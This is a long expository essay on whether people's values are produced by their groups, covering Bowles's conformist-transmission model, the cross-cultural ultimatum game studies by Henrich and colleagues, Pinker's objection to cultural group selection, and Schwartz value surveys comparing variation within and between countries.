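# Are Values the Product of the Group? How Culture and Group Identity Shape What Individuals Want, and Where the Person Ends

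## What it would mean for a group to produce a person's values

Economists, psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have each studied part of the question of whether people's values are their own or come from the groups they belong to. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes proposed to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, full grown and without any dealings with one another. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998), a survey of how economic institutions change what people want, traced back to that picture a standard assumption of economics, that people arrive with their wants already formed. The opposite view is that a person's values are a by-product of membership in a nation, a class or a tribe. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from the word "produce", which can mean several things.

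A woman grew up in a village where grown children take in their ageing parents. She now lives in a city and spends most weekends looking after her father. When asked why, she says that a daughter owes it, and her cousins would say the same. The claim that her sense of duty came from the village could mean three things. It could mean that she learned the duty there. It could mean that she would have looked after him anyway, because people from her village do, and that she calls it "duty" only afterwards. Or it could mean that the duty is only partly inside her, because the village's way of treating old people is part of what she means by "owes".

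### Values, preferences, norms and utility functions

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what is worth wanting or doing. In his summary *Understanding values*, Schwartz, the psychologist whose list of ten basic values sociologists use most often, separates values from norms and attitudes because values apply beyond specific actions and situations. He adds that each person ranks her values by importance. The daughter may also value achievement at work, and a colleague with the same two values in the opposite order will spend his weekends differently.

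A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a comparative evaluation that belongs to some agent, who may be an individual or a collective. The daughter prefers driving to her father's house to a weekend of rest. Values are among the things that explain preferences, and one value can stand behind hundreds of them. (Bowles uses "preference" far more broadly, for any attribute of a person that accounts for her actions alongside her beliefs and capacities: values, but also habits, addictions and a liking for ice cream. So evidence about preferences in his sense is not always evidence about values.)

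A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. From outside, following a norm and holding a value can look identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. They clearly felt bound by the norm of sharing, or they could have hunted together and kept the meat. But they tried to escape the norm, and people don't usually try to escape what they value, though hunger can outweigh a value too. Similarly, the daughter could be visiting her father because her aunts would talk if she stayed away.

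A utility function represents consistent preferences by assigning higher numbers to preferred options. Suppose a woman would rather take her father in than hire a carer, and would rather hire a carer than leave him alone. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 900, 20 and 1, because u(A) only has to be greater than u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. Such numbers exist only if her preferences are complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). If she preferred hiring a carer to taking him in, taking him in to leaving him alone, and leaving him alone to hiring a carer, no numbers could represent her preferences.

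Decision theorists use gambles to measure how much she prefers one option to another. They assign 1 to taking him in and 0 to leaving him alone. If she is indifferent between a carer for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of being able to take him in and a 20 per cent chance that he ends up alone, the carer gets 0.8. That number is still a summary of how she ranks gambles, and the procedure does not require it to be stored in her head.

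Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically take utilities to be psychologically real, while economists take them only to represent preferences. He sides with the philosophers where the aim is to describe people. Some hold that specific areas of the brain literally compute utility, a claim that *The futile search for true utility* (2013) gives reasons to doubt. For the question about groups, the economists' reading is safer. On that reading, if a village "changed her utility function", it changed how she ranks her options, but we can't tell from the utility numbers whether a value or fear of gossip caused the change. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* similarly argues that the everyday explanation of a choice comes indirectly, when an observer infers more basic attitudes from a pattern of preferences.

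### The causal, epiphenomenal and constitutive claims

The causal claim is that groups bring about the values their members hold. Hardly anyone disputes this general claim, although the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that a single fixed set of tastes underlies all the apparent variety. Bowles thought his own claim that economic institutions shape values was more likely to seem banal than controversial. How groups shape values, and how much of a person they shape, are open questions. Bowles compared learning a preference to picking up an accent, which people may do unintentionally. He cited the linguist William Labov, who concluded from fieldwork in Philadelphia that people get their basic language system from friends and competitors, not from teachers or radio announcers. He also cited cross-cultural work by Robert Edgerton in which membership of a particular tribe predicted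 people's value orientations independently of their livelihood and the local ecology.

One mechanism behind such patterns is conformist transmission, in which learners copy a common trait more often because it is common, whatever it pays. Bowles put it into a small model. Let *p* be the share of people who hold the duty to parents, α the weight of commonness (as against payoff) in what children pick up, σ the strength of its pull, and *k* the share at which commonness pulls neither way. The share of dutiful people stops changing when

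ασ(*p* − *k*) / (1 − α) = *b*(undutiful) − *b*(dutiful),

where *b* is the average payoff to each type. With α and *k* at one half and σ at 1, a population can rest with 80 per cent of its members dutiful although the dutiful do worse by 0.3 units of payoff. This is a model and not a finding. Still, it makes one version of the causal claim exact: the daughter could have the duty because it was common around her, and not because it did her any good.

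The much stronger epiphenomenal claim is that people have values, but these are by-products of group identity and don't themselves explain what people do. On this view, the daughter does what people from her village do, and her sense of duty accompanies her actions without causing them. Several respectable positions are close to this one. Swidler, in *Culture in Action*, argues that culture shapes action by giving people a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles, not by supplying the ultimate values they pursue. Ross (2012), in *The Evolution of Individualistic Norms*, points out that mainstream microeconomists have carefully avoided taking a position on whether conscious deliberation causes economic behaviour or only rationalises it afterwards. Neither position is quite the epiphenomenal claim, since neither holds that group identity explains behaviour instead.

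The causal claim does not imply the epiphenomenal one, though people easily move from the first to the second. If a village teaches a boy to swim, the village caused the skill, but the skill still keeps him afloat when he falls off a boat. An earlier cause does not make a later one ineffective. To show that the daughter's duty is inert, one would have to show that the village influences her actions without acting through that duty.

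The constitutive claim is that a person's social relations are part of what her values are, and not only a cause of them. A woman can owe care *as a daughter*, for example, only if there is a practice in which daughters, rather than sons or the state, owe it. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, notes that cultural psychologists now locate values such as filial duty in social structures, and suggests that values may have their deepest influence through a society's rules and procedures, including on people who do not personally endorse them. Philosophers have reached the constitutive claim through thought experiments such as Tyler Burge's patient, whose thoughts about arthritis depend on how his community uses the word, and Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook. Values can still have effects if the claim is true, just as a banknote can buy bread even though it is money only because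 of a banking system.

### Two tests

The epiphenomenal claim has a consequence that researchers can check. If the village moves the daughter directly, with the feeling of duty as a side effect, then an observer who already knows where she comes from should gain nothing by learning how strongly she endorses the duty. In symbols,

P(action | group, value) = P(action | group).

If the village affects caring by instilling the duty, then among people from the same village, those who hold the duty more strongly should do more of the caring, and the equality fails.

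The test is easy to misuse. It works only where members of a group differ. If everyone in the village holds the duty equally, knowing about it adds nothing to a forecast, even if the duty is the whole reason they act. The result also depends on how finely the groups are divided. If they are narrowed from nation to village to family to the eldest daughter of one widower, membership will predict almost anything, because the group has shrunk to the person. And a value can add to the forecast without causing the action. Oyserman notes that people may infer their values from their behaviour, so a daughter who visits her father every weekend may conclude that she must believe in the duty.

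With those cautions, the evidence leans against the sweeping epiphenomenal claim. Miles (2015), in *Using Culture and Identities to Improve Models of Action*, used survey data from 25 European nations and found that people's values predicted 15 kinds of self-reported behaviour, in areas as different as family and religion. Which behaviours they predicted varied by country. So nationality matters, but a person's values carry information that nationality doesn't. However, a nation is a very coarse group, and the values were self-reported too. Miles added a real-time decision task in an online survey to strengthen the case that values affect behaviour.

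Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, are unpersuaded by this line of research. They recall the Southern landowners whom Gunnar Myrdal interviewed for his study of race in America, published in 1944. The landowners spoke earnestly about the importance of honesty and bragged about cheating Black people. The racial divide, rather than the value they professed, predicts their conduct. One could reply that the landowners did value honesty, but only among whites. Martin and Lembo answer that nobody can then state the value without listing the occasions on which people act on it. If researchers instead define values as whatever drives behaviour, the claim that values are epiphenomenal becomes false by definition, and even a rock rolling downhill counts as having values. Their objection seems right against anyone who infers a value from the conduct it is supposed to explain.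 It has less force where the value and the conduct are measured separately, as they were in Miles's work (though Martin and Lembo also doubt that ratings of items like "pleasure" and "wealth" capture values at all).

People may also act on what they believe others expect, rather than on their own values. In a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on norms, discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society says one should do, rather than on what they themselves thought. A fair version of the test therefore has to hold fixed both a person's group membership and her beliefs about what others expect.

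Bowles tests whether a value persists when a person leaves the setting that produced it, whereas the epiphenomenal test keeps her inside the group and looks for what the value adds. He reasons that institutions can change behaviour either by changing incentives, so that people with the same wants act differently, or by changing the wants themselves. Only a change in wants will explain what people do in situations other than the one that produced it, so a value that passes the test is an internalised one.

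Suppose the daughter moves abroad, to a country where old people live in state homes and nobody has heard of her family. If she stops calling and sending money within a year, her behaviour had depended on the village around her. If she turns down a promotion to be near her father, or starts looking in on the old man next door, she still holds the duty herself. An emigrant who still dreads what her aunts will say on the phone, though, has not fully left the setting. The two tests can also disagree. In a village where everyone is equally dutiful, knowing that someone is dutiful doesn't improve a forecast of what she will do at home, and only someone's departure would show that the duty influences behaviour.

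The evidence Bowles offered for internalisation in general is only suggestive. Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and, in under four hours, shifted their answers to questions about family, fraternity and way of life, none of which the tasks had mentioned. The breadth of that shift is remarkable, but a change produced in four hours falls short of a lasting standard. Bowles also drew on Leon Festinger, the psychologist of cognitive dissonance, who expected a factory worker promoted to foreman to adopt the opinions of foremen quite rapidly, because giving orders clashes with what he believed before. Bowles read this as a way for new circumstances to create new preferences. But the worker's old preferences equally fail Bowles's test, since his earlier beliefs would not survive the change of job.

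### Explaining through individuals and justifying by them

Suppose the duty came from the village and passes both tests. People who feel that its origin lowers its standing, or that its origin gives the village a say in the matter, are confusing two doctrines.

Descriptive individualism is the view that explanations of social life rest on what individuals do and why. On this view, a village's actions are the actions its members take, for reasons they have. Normative individualism is the view that justification ultimately rests on individuals' judgments and welfare. (Ross calls the explanatory view "methodological" and uses "descriptive" for a narrower thesis, that people mostly act for their own welfare or that of particular people they care about.) Both the explanatory view and Ross's narrower thesis are logically independent of normative individualism. A reformer can consistently believe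 that the clan explains nearly everything its members want and object to its rules solely because they make the daughters miserable. It is also consistent for a traditionalist to trace every custom to the choices of particular ancestors while holding that the family line has claims that none of its living members feels.

The two doctrines are often held together because one has so often served as an argument for the other. Friedrich Hayek held that individuals should be sovereign over their own welfare because only they have full information about their priorities and how these fit together. Ross argues that this kind of reasoning is circular, because it treats private deliberation as the source of public deliberation when everyone admits that influence also runs strongly the other way. His example is "team reasoning", in which a footballer starts from "What is best for us?" rather than "What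 is best for me?". Theorists usually describe this as the player reframing an individual utility function in terms of the team. Ross replies that the formal theory and the evidence equally allow us to take the team's function as basic and the player's as the reframing. That seems correct, since a utility function is a representation and not a physical part of a person, and it means that the mathematics of choice cannot settle where the individual stops.

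### The boundary problem

The boundary problem is the difficulty of saying which of the things that guide a person belong to her and which belong to her social environment. It contains two questions that are easy to confuse: which influences formed a value, and which influences are part of it.

The mother's lectures helped form the daughter's duty, but if the mother died twenty years ago, it would be odd to call the lectures part of the duty now. Her brother's promise to take every other weekend had no role in forming the duty, yet it may well be part of what the duty is now, since she owes her father half the weekends and not all of them. One can in principle trace how a duty formed, but there is no natural place to stop. The grandmother, the inheritance law and the language shaped the mother in turn, and if every outside cause counted against ownership, a person would own none of her values.

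The question about parts concerns the present, and it is harder to say what would settle it. Vernon Smith's programme in experimental economics, as Ross describes it, studies influences on choice that people store in their institutions and surroundings, and that may have no counterpart in any individual's mind. Such an influence could be counted as part of the person choosing or as part of her surroundings. Removing it to see whether the value disappears would not decide between the two, because a value can depend on something that is not part of it, as the daughter's sense of what she owes her father depends on her having air to breathe.

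## Offers in the ultimatum game across fifteen small-scale societies

Researchers can study the causal claim without settling where a person ends and her surroundings begin. If groups shape what their members want, people from different groups should choose differently even when they face the same choice, for similar stakes, with an anonymous partner. In the late 1990s, a team of anthropologists and economists looked for such differences in fifteen small-scale societies, including whale hunters in Indonesia and herders in Mongolia. They mainly used the ultimatum game, a bargaining game with two moves.

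### What self-interest predicts

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter provisionally gives a sum of money to one player, the proposer, who offers some of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, he keeps the offer and the proposer keeps the rest. If he refuses, neither gets anything. In the team's version, the players played only once and never learned each other's identity.

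Suppose the sum is 100 coins, and each player wants only money and knows that the other does too. A responder who is offered one coin has to choose between one and none, so he takes it. The proposer can work this out, so she offers one coin and keeps 99.

University students, by contrast, most often offer half, offer between 40 and 45 per cent on average, and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time, according to Henrich, Boyd and colleagues in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005). Larger stakes barely change this, and Americans have turned down offers of about 80 dollars out of 400. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta all played in much the same way, but because the experimenters had sampled only students, these results could not establish that a taste for fairness is common to all humans.

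In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who practise slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26 per cent and the most common was 15 per cent. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent, and responders refused only one. Henrich then ran the same protocol with graduate students in Los Angeles, choosing students who knew him personally because the Machiguenga had known him too. The students offered 48 per cent on average.

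Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, recall that nobody knew whether this was a fluke of the circumstances or a real difference between peoples. In November 1997, twelve experienced fieldworkers met several economists for three days and adapted the game for people who could not read. The fieldworkers then ran it with 564 pairs of players, for stakes worth at least a day's local wages. These are the results from ten of the fifteen societies:

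| Society | Country and livelihood | Proposers | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia, whale hunting | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) |
| Aché | Paraguay, gardening and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma | Kenya, herding | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar | Ecuador, gardening | 14 | 43% | 2 of 15 |
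| Gnau | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia, gardening | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Tanzania, foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Peru, gardening | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Ecuador, gardening | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. But unlike students, responders in about half of the societies accepted nearly any offer, as the selfish model predicts. Au and Gnau responders even refused offers of more than half, about as often as they refused low ones.

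Several of these patterns resemble how people give and share in daily life. In Au and Gnau villages, a gift creates a debt that the giver may call in at an inconvenient time, so people often turn down large, unrequested gifts. Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and everyone shares it. Hadza hunters also share, largely because they fear gossip and ostracism, but some wait until nightfall to sneak meat into their shelters. The Aché and the Hadza have both lived by foraging, yet the Aché made some of the highest offers and refused none, while the Hadza made low offers and refused almost a quarter of them.

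*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), the first short report by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, suggests that players asked themselves what familiar situation the game resembled and acted accordingly. That is plausible, but the Aché are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The researcher there, Kim Hill, explained the game by comparing it to the way the Aché divide the fat of game animals, so he may have suggested the analogy himself. The method was also unusual in Lamalera, where players divided packets of cigarettes to avoid the appearance of gambling, and responders saw offers that the researcher had made up. Differences in method can't explain all the variation in offers, though. John Patton used the same protocol with the Achuar and the Quichua and got averages of 43 and 25 per cent.

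### What separates the groups

To find out why some groups offered more, the fieldworkers ranked the societies by standing in a line, each representing the people he or she had studied, and swapping places until nobody needed to move. They did this once for "payoffs to cooperation", meaning how much people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family, and again for "market integration", meaning how much people buy, sell and work for wages. The whale hunters of Lamalera ranked highest for cooperation because a dozen or more men crew each canoe. The Machiguenga and the Tsimane ranked near the bottom because each family can more or less support itself.

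Average offers rose with both rankings in each of two reports by Henrich and colleagues. The rankings explained 68 per cent of the variance in average offers between groups in the 2001 report, but 47 per cent in the 2005 report. Between the reports, the team replaced plain market integration with an index that averages it with settlement size and political complexity. They also revised some of the data, which lowered the Aché average from 51 to 48 per cent. The later figure includes a correction for the number of predictors, which matters with only 17 data points (the team split two of the societies in half). Without the correction it would be about 54 per cent, so most of the gap remains. The exact percentage depends heavily on how the index is built, so it is unreliable.

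The 2005 equation is

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 0.012 × (market index).

Lamalera scores 7 for cooperation and 9 for markets, which gives a predicted offer of 52 per cent against an actual 57. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, and their predicted offer is 34 per cent against an actual average of 26. The Orma score only 2 for cooperation but 9.25 for markets, and their predicted offer of 41 per cent is close to the actual 44. The equation puts the three societies in the right order, but its predictions span a narrower range than the actual offers.

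Henrich and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether markets or fairness came first. People who already deal fairly with strangers may simply find it easier to trade with them. The data on individuals also count against the simplest explanation, that each trader learns fairness by trading, because the people in a society who trade the most should then make the highest offers. Wage labour was unrelated to offers in six of the societies, with the Orma as the only clear exception. Among the Tsimane, a village's distance by river from the market town made no difference either, and the best predictor of a player's offer was the player's village. If markets affect offers at all, they seem to do so through something that neighbours share.

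Like wage labour, age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not improve predictions of a proposer's offer across the whole sample once the proposer's group was known. There were scattered exceptions within particular groups: Tsimane men offered slightly more than Tsimane women, and wealth mattered in one of twelve data sets.

The facts about individuals that failed to predict behaviour are demographic, so their failure doesn't establish the epiphenomenal claim, even though group membership does predict behaviour. A Machiguenga man who cares about fairness may be the same age as a neighbour who doesn't, and have just as much land. The team did not measure each player's values, so they could not test whether values improve the forecast. They also found that group membership accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers. (The 47 per cent figure concerns group averages,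 which leave out differences between members.) The other 88 per cent is variation within groups. Some of it is surely confusion or whim, but some may come from differences in what people value, and value surveys and twin studies measure variation within groups directly.

Groups can differ in their offers even when they live together. The Achuar and the Quichua in Patton's study share one settlement, Conambo, and often intermarry. Patton paired them at random, so both groups faced the same mix of responders, but the Achuar still offered far more. Mongols and Kazakhs in Mongolia, by contrast, differ greatly in culture, with separate languages and histories, but their average offers were within a percentage point of each other.

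### How a costly trait can spread

Anyone who offers 43 per cent when 25 per cent would be accepted gives up money. If people copied whoever was doing best, such generosity should disappear, especially in a place like Conambo, where people can see their neighbours offering less. But Bowles, who was on the team, had already published a model in which it can persist. The model, which also underlies the earlier example of the dutiful village, combines conformist transmission with the copying of success.

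Take two traits that nobody can hold together, sharing and keeping, and let *p* be the proportion of people who share. In each generation, people meet in pairs and play some game, and its results give sharers an average payoff of *b*(share) and keepers an average payoff of *b*(keep). Children then adopt one trait or the other. The number of copies that each sharer leaves behind is

*r*(share) = 1 + ασ(*p* − *k*) + (1 − α)(*b*(share) − *b*(keep)),

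and the number for each keeper is

*r*(keep) = 1 − ασ(*p* − *k*) − (1 − α)(*b*(share) − *b*(keep)).

The middle term is the pull of the majority, with strength σ and neutral point *k*, and the last term is the pull of success. As before, α is the weight on the first as against the second. Sharing gains ground whenever *r*(share) is greater than *r*(keep), which happens when

ασ(*p* − *k*) > (1 − α)(*b*(keep) − *b*(share)).

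With the numbers from the dutiful village (α and *k* at 0.5, σ at 1, and a constant payoff loss of 0.3), the condition reduces to *p* − 0.5 > 0.3, so sharing spreads when more than 80 per cent of people share. In a village where 90 per cent share, each sharer leaves 1.05 copies and each keeper 0.95, so about 91 per cent of the next generation share. In a village where 70 per cent share, each sharer leaves 0.95 copies and each keeper 1.05, so sharing falls to about 68 per cent. If this continues, everyone in the first village will share and nobody in the second will, although the two have the same economy and sharing reduces payoffs by the same amount in both.

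A village at exactly 80 per cent would stay there only until a family moved in or out. That makes 80 per cent a tipping point, so the dutiful village could rest at that level but could not be expected to return to it after a disturbance. Bowles illustrated a different case, in which the cost of a trait grows as the trait becomes common (keepers might profit more when there are more sharers to exploit). If the loss is 2*p* − 1.3 instead of a constant, it is still 0.3 at 80 per cent. At 90 per cent it is 0.5, more than the 0.4 that conformism supplies, so sharing declines. At 70 per cent it is only 0.1, and sharing grows. The village now settles at 80 per cent from either side, with a permanent minority of keepers.

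In this model, economic institutions can change what people want without anyone intending it. They can alter the payoffs, or the people whom children take as models. Bowles cites a study of a Mexican village by Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby, who found that people seen by their neighbours as misfits prospered when the economy changed, and then gained influence over schools and laws. Institutions also affect who meets whom. Suppose that a fifth of a population shares, and that people seek out their own kind for half of their meetings and meet at random for the rest. A sharer will then meet another sharer 60 per cent of the time, while a keeper will meet a sharer 10 per cent of the time. If the game rewards mutual sharing, this can eliminate the sharers' payoff loss.

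Conforming can lead people to copy behaviour that leaves them worse off, but finding out what works takes effort, so someone who sometimes just follows the majority can do better overall than someone who investigates everything. Bowles cites food preferences as evidence that people acquire tastes by conforming. Ethnic groups keep distinctive preferences for generations, yet children's tastes resemble their own parents' very little, which suggests that they pick up their tastes from the wider group. This evidence is indirect, however, and the team did not measure α or σ in any of the fifteen societies. The model explains how neighbouring groups could stay different, but it does not establish that the Achuar and the Quichua differ for that reason.

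### Cultural group selection and Pinker's objection

Sharing leaves the sharer worse off in this example, but it may still be good for the village. If it lets people hunt whales or dig wells together, a village where everyone shares will be richer than one where nobody does. The richer village may then grow faster, take land from its neighbours or attract imitators. In that way, a trait that never gives individuals an advantage within their own village could spread across a region. This process is called cultural group selection. Conformism aids it by making the members of each group alike and keeping the groups different.

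The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that the idea of group selection adds nothing to what historians already knew, which is that some societies have customs that help them grow or conquer. Natural selection is a precise mechanism in which things copy themselves with random errors, and the errors that help copying accumulate over many generations. Human groups, he says, do not work this way. The Roman Empire conquered the ancient world itself, rather than splitting into many little empires that outnumbered the offspring of its rivals. New institutions are also not random errors, since leaders and visionaries design them to meet a need.

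Pinker also argues that an inborn willingness to lose out for the sake of the group would die out, because any immigrant or mutant who looked after himself would leave more descendants. When people do sacrifice themselves, he contends, someone has usually coerced or manipulated them. Armies have relied on conscription, the threat of execution and promises of paradise. Natural selection could easily favour people who urge others to sacrifice themselves.

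Henrich, Boyd and Richerson were among those who responded to Pinker's essay on the website Edge, and the conformism model offers one good reply to it. Pinker's argument about the selfish immigrant holds for genes, and it would hold for culture if people copied only success, but in the model they also copy the majority. If ten keepers join a village of ninety sharers, they earn more than the sharers, but their proportion of the village still shrinks because their children grow up among people who share. If thirty keepers join seventy sharers, sharing collapses. The model predicts when a custom will survive newcomers, so it does more than redescribe history.

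Coercion also fits the cultural account better than Pinker allows. If warriors fight because their neighbours shame cowards, then shaming cowards is a custom of the group, and the group may win wars because of it. If Pinker's history is right, he has refuted the view that people are born willing to die for the tribe. But the cultural account requires only that people learn the standards around them and help to enforce them.

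He seems to be right on two points, however. The comparison with genes is loose, and it matters little whether the process is called "selection". More importantly, the games are not evidence that it happened. The fifteen societies differ in how people divide money, but Henrich and colleagues did not show that groups with higher offers had displaced groups with lower ones, or that the Machiguenga, who live largely as separate families, would be better off if they shared more. A norm that benefits "the group" may also mostly benefit the people at the top of it. Anyone who defends a value because it holds a society together should remember this.

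### Do the offers express values?

A high offer, which this section has so far treated as a sign of generosity, may show only that the proposer fears a refusal. If responders always accept 40 per cent and always refuse 20, a proposer who cares only about money will offer 40 rather than 20.

The team used the refusals in each society to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. In nearly every society where they could do this, the average offer was higher than this estimate. Dislike of risk does not explain the difference very well. It would explain the offers of the Shona farmers of Zimbabwe only if they would give up an even chance of nine dollars in return for four cents. When researchers tested attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania, both groups liked gambles.

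Proposers did not know the refusal rates, though, and a cautious one might have assumed the worst. Henrich and colleagues simulated a thousand estimates of the most profitable offer for each group and compared the most pessimistic estimate with the average offer. The estimate was 25 per cent for the Machiguenga, who offered 26 on average, and 40 per cent for the Orma, who offered 43. So in several societies a selfish but cautious proposer could have made much the same offers as a fair-minded one. The researchers concede this, and it seriously weakens any argument that infers values directly from offers.

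A variant called the dictator game helps show how much fear of refusal affects offers, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. In the three societies that played it, the Orma gave 31 per cent on average, compared with 44 in the ultimatum game, the Hadza gave 20, compared with 33, and the Tsimane gave 32, compared with 37. Fear of refusal may therefore explain some of the Hadza offers, but it explains little of the Tsimane offers.

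Refusals are better evidence than offers, because the responder moves last. He doesn't have to guess what anyone will do, and he gives up money by saying no. When Hadza responders refused nine of the 21 offers that were worth a fifth or less, they must have wanted something besides money. An Au villager who turns down 60 per cent may want to avoid a debt, even though an anonymous stranger could never collect it. Either he failed to believe in the anonymity, or he has taken a standard from village life into a setting where it serves no purpose. (The researchers talked to players afterwards in many of the societies, and these conversations mostly convinced them that people did not expect their choices to become public.)

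Pinker offers another explanation of such behaviour. He argues that human intuitions about cooperation developed in a world where nobody could count on staying anonymous or never meeting the other person again, so people still protect their reputations even when an experimenter tells them they needn't. He may well be right about the origin of these intuitions, but a man who refuses an insulting offer out of anger is really angry, whatever evolutionary purpose anger once served. Pinker says much the same when he denies that his theory makes generosity a sham.

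There is more reason to doubt that the games reveal *general* standards. In the public goods game, players pay into a common pot, the experimenter increases it by half or doubles it, and everyone gets an equal share regardless of what they paid in. When the Orma played, they immediately named it after the *harambee*, a village collection for building a school or a road, to which richer households are expected to give more. Richer Orma did contribute more to the pot, but they did not make higher offers in the ultimatum game, which nobody associated with a *harambee*. The players seem to have recognised a situation and applied the rule for it, which looks more like following a norm than acting on a lasting standard that covers many situations. However, societies that gave more in one of the two games tended to give more in the other, which is some evidence for general standards. The correlation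 was 0.79, but it rests on six societies.

A low offer is just as hard to interpret. In an essay on the website Evonomics, Henrich says such games measure "market norms" for brief dealings in cash, not generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A Machiguenga man who offers a stranger only a quarter of the money may take the rest home to his relatives, and he may think this is what a decent person does. He and a student in Los Angeles could both value generosity but disagree about whom they should be generous to.

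The Hadza also show how hard it is to tell an internalised value from a local habit. People in the largest camp offered 40 per cent on average, and those in the smaller camps offered 27 per cent. The camps are temporary, and families move freely between them. If someone from the largest camp moved to a small one and still offered 40 per cent, she would pass Bowles's test, because she would have kept her standard in a new setting. If she dropped to 27 per cent, she had only been following the local habit. The researchers observed each player in only one camp, so their figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

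## Value surveys across countries and studies of twins

About 88 per cent of the variation in ultimatum offers was within groups, but nobody had measured what the individual players valued. Survey researchers have tried to measure people's values in dozens of countries, and behavioural geneticists have tried to do so with twins. If nations produced their members' values, compatriots should mostly agree with each other and disagree with foreigners. If families produced them, children raised in the same home should resemble each other about equally, whether they share all their genes or half.

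### Schwartz's ten values

Much of this research uses Schwartz's list of ten values. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) distinguishes the values by the goal behind each and reports evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. The values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people one is close to), tradition, conformity and security.

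Pursuing one value often helps with some of the others and hinders the rest. Someone who wants power over other people will often have to set benevolence aside, and someone who loves novelty will find tradition confining. Schwartz therefore arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. One axis has openness to change at one end and conservation (tradition, conformity and security) at the other, and the second axis runs from concern for others to self-enhancement.

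In one version of the questionnaire, people read short portraits, such as one of a person who thinks it important to be rich and own expensive things, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents a version with 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. It recommends "centring" the answers before comparing people, which means subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. A woman who gives benevolence 6 and achievement 5, and averages 5 overall, gets centred scores of 1 and 0. Her neighbour, who gives them 5 and 4 and averages 4, gets the same scores.

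Centring removes the effect of a tendency to give high ratings, but it also means that the scores measure only priorities. If a whole nation came to care more about everything, its centred scores would not change.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

To compare nations with individuals, researchers split the variance of the answers into two parts. One is the variance of the country averages around the overall average, V(between). The other is the variance of people around the average of their own country, V(within). The share that lies between countries is

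V(between) / (V(between) + V(within)).

Take two countries of equal size whose average scores for conformity are 4.0 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each. The overall average is 4.2, and each country is 0.2 away from it, so V(between) is 0.2², or 0.04, while V(within) is 1. The share is 0.04/1.04, about 4 per cent. If we pick one person at random from each country, the one from the higher-scoring country will have the higher score about 61 per cent of the time. (The difference between two such scores has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √2, and 61 per cent of a bell curve with that shape lies above zero.)

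Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, recommend that researchers also report how far the two distributions overlap. For two equal groups with bell-shaped scores, all these measures follow from the gap between the averages:

| Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Variance between groups | Overlap | Chance that the person from the higher group scores higher |
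|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 92% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 84% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 69% | 71% |
| 1.6 | 39% | 42% | 87% |

Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between two groups' averages large, yet groups that far apart still overlap by more than two thirds. Hanel and his co-authors compared 60 countries pair by pair on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values, and also compared people by sex, age, education, income and religion. The average overlap was above 90 per cent. The widest gap between any two countries in trust in science was 1.6, between India and Libya, but the average in both countries was still on the trusting side of the scale.

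In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) tested how far values depend on nationality. They used three questionnaires, each with a different sample: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, a representative 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and a representative 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Nearly everywhere, people gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a cultural value, in the sense of a meaning that members of one society share and outsiders don't.

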